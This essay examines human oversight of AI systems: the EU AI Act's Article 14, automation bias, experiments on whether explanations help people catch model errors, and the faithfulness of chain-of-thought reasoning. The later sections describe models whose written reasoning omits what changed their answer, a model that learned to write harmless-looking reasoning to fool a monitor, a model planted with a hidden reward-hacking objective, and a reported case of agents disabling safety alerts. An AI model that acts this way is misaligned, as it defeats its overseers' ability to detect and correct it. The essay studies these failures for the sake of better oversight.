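Suppose a loan officer oversees the credit model, and the company that supplies income data starts sending weekly figures instead of monthly ones. The model now receives an income of about 800 euros for an applicant who earns 3,500 euros a month, has arrears and lives outside the flagged postcodes. The score falls from 0.5 to −2, and the model refuses the loan. Every replay returns −2, because the trace contains the wrong income. But an officer who knows that the model approves anyone earning more than 3,000 euros a month can see from the application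 form that something is wrong.

The officer should then stop the model and have someone convert the incomes to monthly figures. Overriding this refusal would help only one applicant, and the model would go on refusing everyone who earns less than about 4,300 euros a month. Lowering the approval threshold would be worse. The model's scores never fall below −2, so a threshold low enough to approve this applicant would approve everybody. Replaying the morning's refusals with the converted incomes shows which decisions to reverse, but replays help only after somebody has suspected the income data.

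### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, which will apply to credit scoring from December 2027. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider must therefore supply the system in a way that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
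- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output, which psychologists call automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, for example with the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

Replay helps with parts of this list. An officer who wants to interpret a refusal can see in the trace which income the model used. Past runs also show a system's limitations, but only those that have already caused trouble. To find the others, somebody has to run the model on cases that haven't come up yet. A replay also can't alert an officer who has stopped paying attention after accepting 200 recommendations in a row.

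The article requires providers to *enable* overseers to do these things, so a system might comply even if its overseers miss most of its errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. If a lender gives officers one minute per application, for instance, they will often approve the system's output automatically, however well the provider has warned against it. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for credit decisions.

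*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that the credit model has a stop button and a manual. In an experiment, the inspector would slip wrong refusals into the officers' queue and count how many the officers caught. Researchers have run many experiments of this kind on people who get advice from an AI system, and the results give reason to doubt that explanations make people better overseers.

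### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on whether people who can see how a model works are better at spotting its mistakes. Across the experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

One version of the model used two features (number of bathrooms and floor area), and another used eight. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same rounded predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

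The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. For each of 12 apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, since on ordinary apartments participants' estimates were less accurate on average than the model's.

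The last two apartments tested whether participants would catch the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it predicted $700,000 more for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms than for the same apartment with one bathroom. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected this overestimate less than those who couldn't. For the other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, participants who had no model made the best estimates.

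A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In the third, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights were better at correcting its mistakes than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note that pointed out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights probably overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd number of bathrooms.

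An overseer also needs information that the weights don't contain. The weights showed that the model valued a third bathroom at 350,000 dollars, but only someone who knows about apartments can tell that this is absurd in a one-bedroom flat. Similarly, the loan officer needed the application form, not just the model's rule. A warning that the income in the model differs from the income on the form might therefore help more than a display of all three formulas. However, the participants in the imaginary New York property market were members of the public with little at stake, and trained overseers might do better.

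### Whether explanations improve decisions

More recent experiments compare people who get only an AI system's answer with people who also get an explanation. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then could change their decision after seeing advice from a system that was right 70% of the time. A control group saw only the advice. The others could also use a dashboard or a chatbot to explore several explanations, including Shapley values, the smallest change that would reverse the advice, and the system's advice on altered applicant profiles.

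The explanations made people agree with the system more often, in 85% to 89% of cases instead of 74%, but did not make them significantly more accurate. When participants had been right at first and the system was wrong, the control group kept the right answer 57% of the time, compared with 29% for dashboard users and 11% for users of a chatbot based on a large language model.

Several of these explanations answer questions that a refused applicant would ask. An overseer needs to know whether the refusal is a mistake, and an accurate account of why the system refused someone is not evidence that it should have. If the system refused an applicant because its income data were wrong, "the applicant would have needed a higher income" accurately explains the refusal, but the refusal is still a mistake.

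Explanations in fluent prose have a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people received predictions about strangers' incomes or students' grades, which a language model justified in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. No style made a meaningful difference to accuracy, but the explanations made people rely more on the predictions, whether right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

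Results from studies of explanations vary more between tasks than a general verdict would suggest. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used visual puzzles, in which people infer the missing panel of a pattern, and verbal logic problems from the US law school entrance exam. Similar studies have involved doctors. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested dermatologists on diagnosing skin cancer, and *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which neurosurgeons read brain scans.

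| Task | Participants | Accuracy with the AI's answer only | Accuracy with an explanation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 306 people in five groups | 62% | 63% to 67% |
| Visual puzzles | 27 people | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Verbal logic | 80 people in four groups | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Skin cancer | 76 dermatologists | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Brain scans | 35 neurosurgeons | 87.7% | 88.5% |

Only the gains in verbal logic and skin cancer are statistically significant. Even among the dermatologists, 20 did worse with explanations, while 34 did better and 22 stayed the same.

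On verbal logic problems, people who saw explanations written by a language model were right 72.5% of the time, while the AI system alone was right only 60% of the time. They still corrected fewer than half of the system's errors (47.5%), but people who saw only its answers corrected just 27.5%. Explanations by human experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%. Explanations likely helped here because a reader can check an argument about a logic problem line by line against the problem itself.

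An apparent benefit of explanations can also come from more accurate advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4, a language model, were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. But asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also raised the accuracy of its diagnoses from 75% to 80%. The reasoning still helped after a statistical adjustment for this difference. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases in which GPT-4's advice was equally right or equally wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit, though this also excluded the cases in which the advice mattered most.

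### Why feeling informed is a poor measure

If a lender asked its officers whether they understand the model instead of running such experiments, their answers would be unreliable, for reasons the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings.

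Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Later researchers found the illusion in experts as well as novices. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may have the illusion too. It distinguishes understanding from the *sense* of understanding, which people can have without understanding.

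Easy access to information may make the illusion worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they could quickly get from a search engine or an AI system. A complete trace could have this effect on an overseer who knows that every value is in the log but has never tried to work out what any of them means. People relied too much on the system in a loan experiment by He and colleagues, who think the illusion may explain why. Users of the most fluent chatbot were also the worst at identifying which facts about an applicant had mattered most to the system.

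Confidence and accuracy also changed separately in the visual puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but left people's confidence almost unchanged. Seeing the explanation that followed raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale without changing their accuracy. The two sometimes agree, as in verbal logic, where the explanations people rated most highly also helped them most. But an overseer can't tell from feeling confident alone whether an explanation has improved their accuracy.

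A lender can test its officers by asking them what would follow if something were different, as philosophers' accounts of understanding suggest. It could show them ten new applicants and ask them to predict the decisions, then show them ten decisions, some of them wrong, and ask which to override. It needs both tests because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that the people who were best at predicting decisions weren't better at judging which to override.

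### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This record is unusually convenient for an overseer because it is in ordinary language, software can log all of it, and a replay can reproduce it. A chain of thought can also affect the answer because it comes first, unlike Claude's mistaken description of how it had added two numbers, which came afterward. But many other things can affect the answer too, and the chain of thought may not include them.

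In 2025, researchers at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning mentions what changed its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer. If the hint changed the answer, a faithful account would mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and that of DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful accounts were longer than the faithful ones, so overseers can't assume that a longer account is more faithful.

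Suppose somebody adds a line to the instructions for the lender's assistant saying that the branch has already lent too much this month. The assistant refuses an applicant and discusses only the arrears in its reasoning. An officer who reads that reasoning will check the arrears, find them correct and let the refusal stand. Rerunning the case without the added line would show what the reasoning left out, but the officer would first have to suspect that the line mattered.

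Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that nobody should treat a model's chain of thought as an explanation without further checks. They consider a chain of thought faithful only if its reasoning is sound, its steps affect the answer, and it discloses all the relevant causes. They collect cases that fail these conditions. In one, a model wrote that the longest side of a triangle was 16 and later used the correct value, 13, without mentioning the correction. In another, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12.

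Barez and colleagues suggest that the gap between a model's chain of thought and its actual computation may come from how transformers work. These networks process information along many paths at once, and a single line of text can describe only some of them. If that is the cause, better training may narrow the gap without closing it. Many researchers overlook this gap. Barez and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret models.

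A researcher can use replay to test whether a step in the reasoning matters by deleting or rewording it, rerunning the model from there and seeing whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably did not depend on that step. The test can mislead, because the edited text may be unlike anything in the model's training and may change the answer for that reason alone. It also doesn't show whether something unwritten affected the answer.

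Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a text that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. Any short account of a large parallel computation has to leave things out. For some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness.

This is a fair correction to the word "unfaithful", but whether the omission matters depends on what the overseer has to do. An account that truthfully mentions the arrears but omits the added instruction is as unhelpful to the lender's officer as a false one, because the instruction is what needs correcting.

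A model's written reasoning can be very useful for oversight even when it is incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe the view that a sound textbook argument helps a doctor check a diagnosis even if the model reached the diagnosis another way, much as explanations helped people with the logic problems. Young cites researchers who argue that written reasoning can still be highly informative for monitoring when it doesn't mirror the computation. If an agent's text contains a plan to delete a customer's records, the overseer has good reason to stop it, whatever else the text omits. Finding no such plan is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

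Developers can also spoil this record by training on it. Barez and colleagues report an experiment in which a monitor's judgement of a model's reasoning counted towards the model's reward in training. The model learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing the harmful strategy.

Young's own tests, published in March 2026, covered 12 models whose weights anyone can download, 498 questions and 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the share of texts that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The share also varied with the kind of hint. It was 53.9% for hints about what the user believed, which is worrying for an assistant whose users want a particular answer. A model's training method predicted its share better than its size did.

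What an overseer can detect also depends on which text they check. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. A lender that logs only what its assistant tells customers would miss most of these acknowledgments. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

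### Looking for a hidden objective

Overseers sometimes need an explanation of a whole pattern of behaviour. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find one. They first taught a language model about supposed flaws in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's replies during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it had apparently learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly.

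Four teams who didn't know the objective then looked for it. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders to look for relevant features inside the model, provoked revealing behaviour with unusual prompts, and searched the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

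The experiment can't show how often audits would succeed on ordinary models, because it involved only four teams and researchers had planted the objective for them to find. But it illustrates what an overseer gains from the right explanation. One of the supposed flaws was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. An overseer who saw the model add chocolate to an unsuitable dish could replay that reply repeatedly and learn only that it was repeatable. They might then train the model to stop adding chocolate but leave the objective's other effects in place. Someone who knew the objective could predict other odd behaviour, test for it, and check whether a correction had removed all of it.

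Companies can't always explain why a system misbehaved when they need to. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed incidents in which its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and that the company lacked a satisfying explanation for them. An overseer can stop a system without knowing why it misbehaved, but it is much harder to decide when it is safe to start it again without knowing that.
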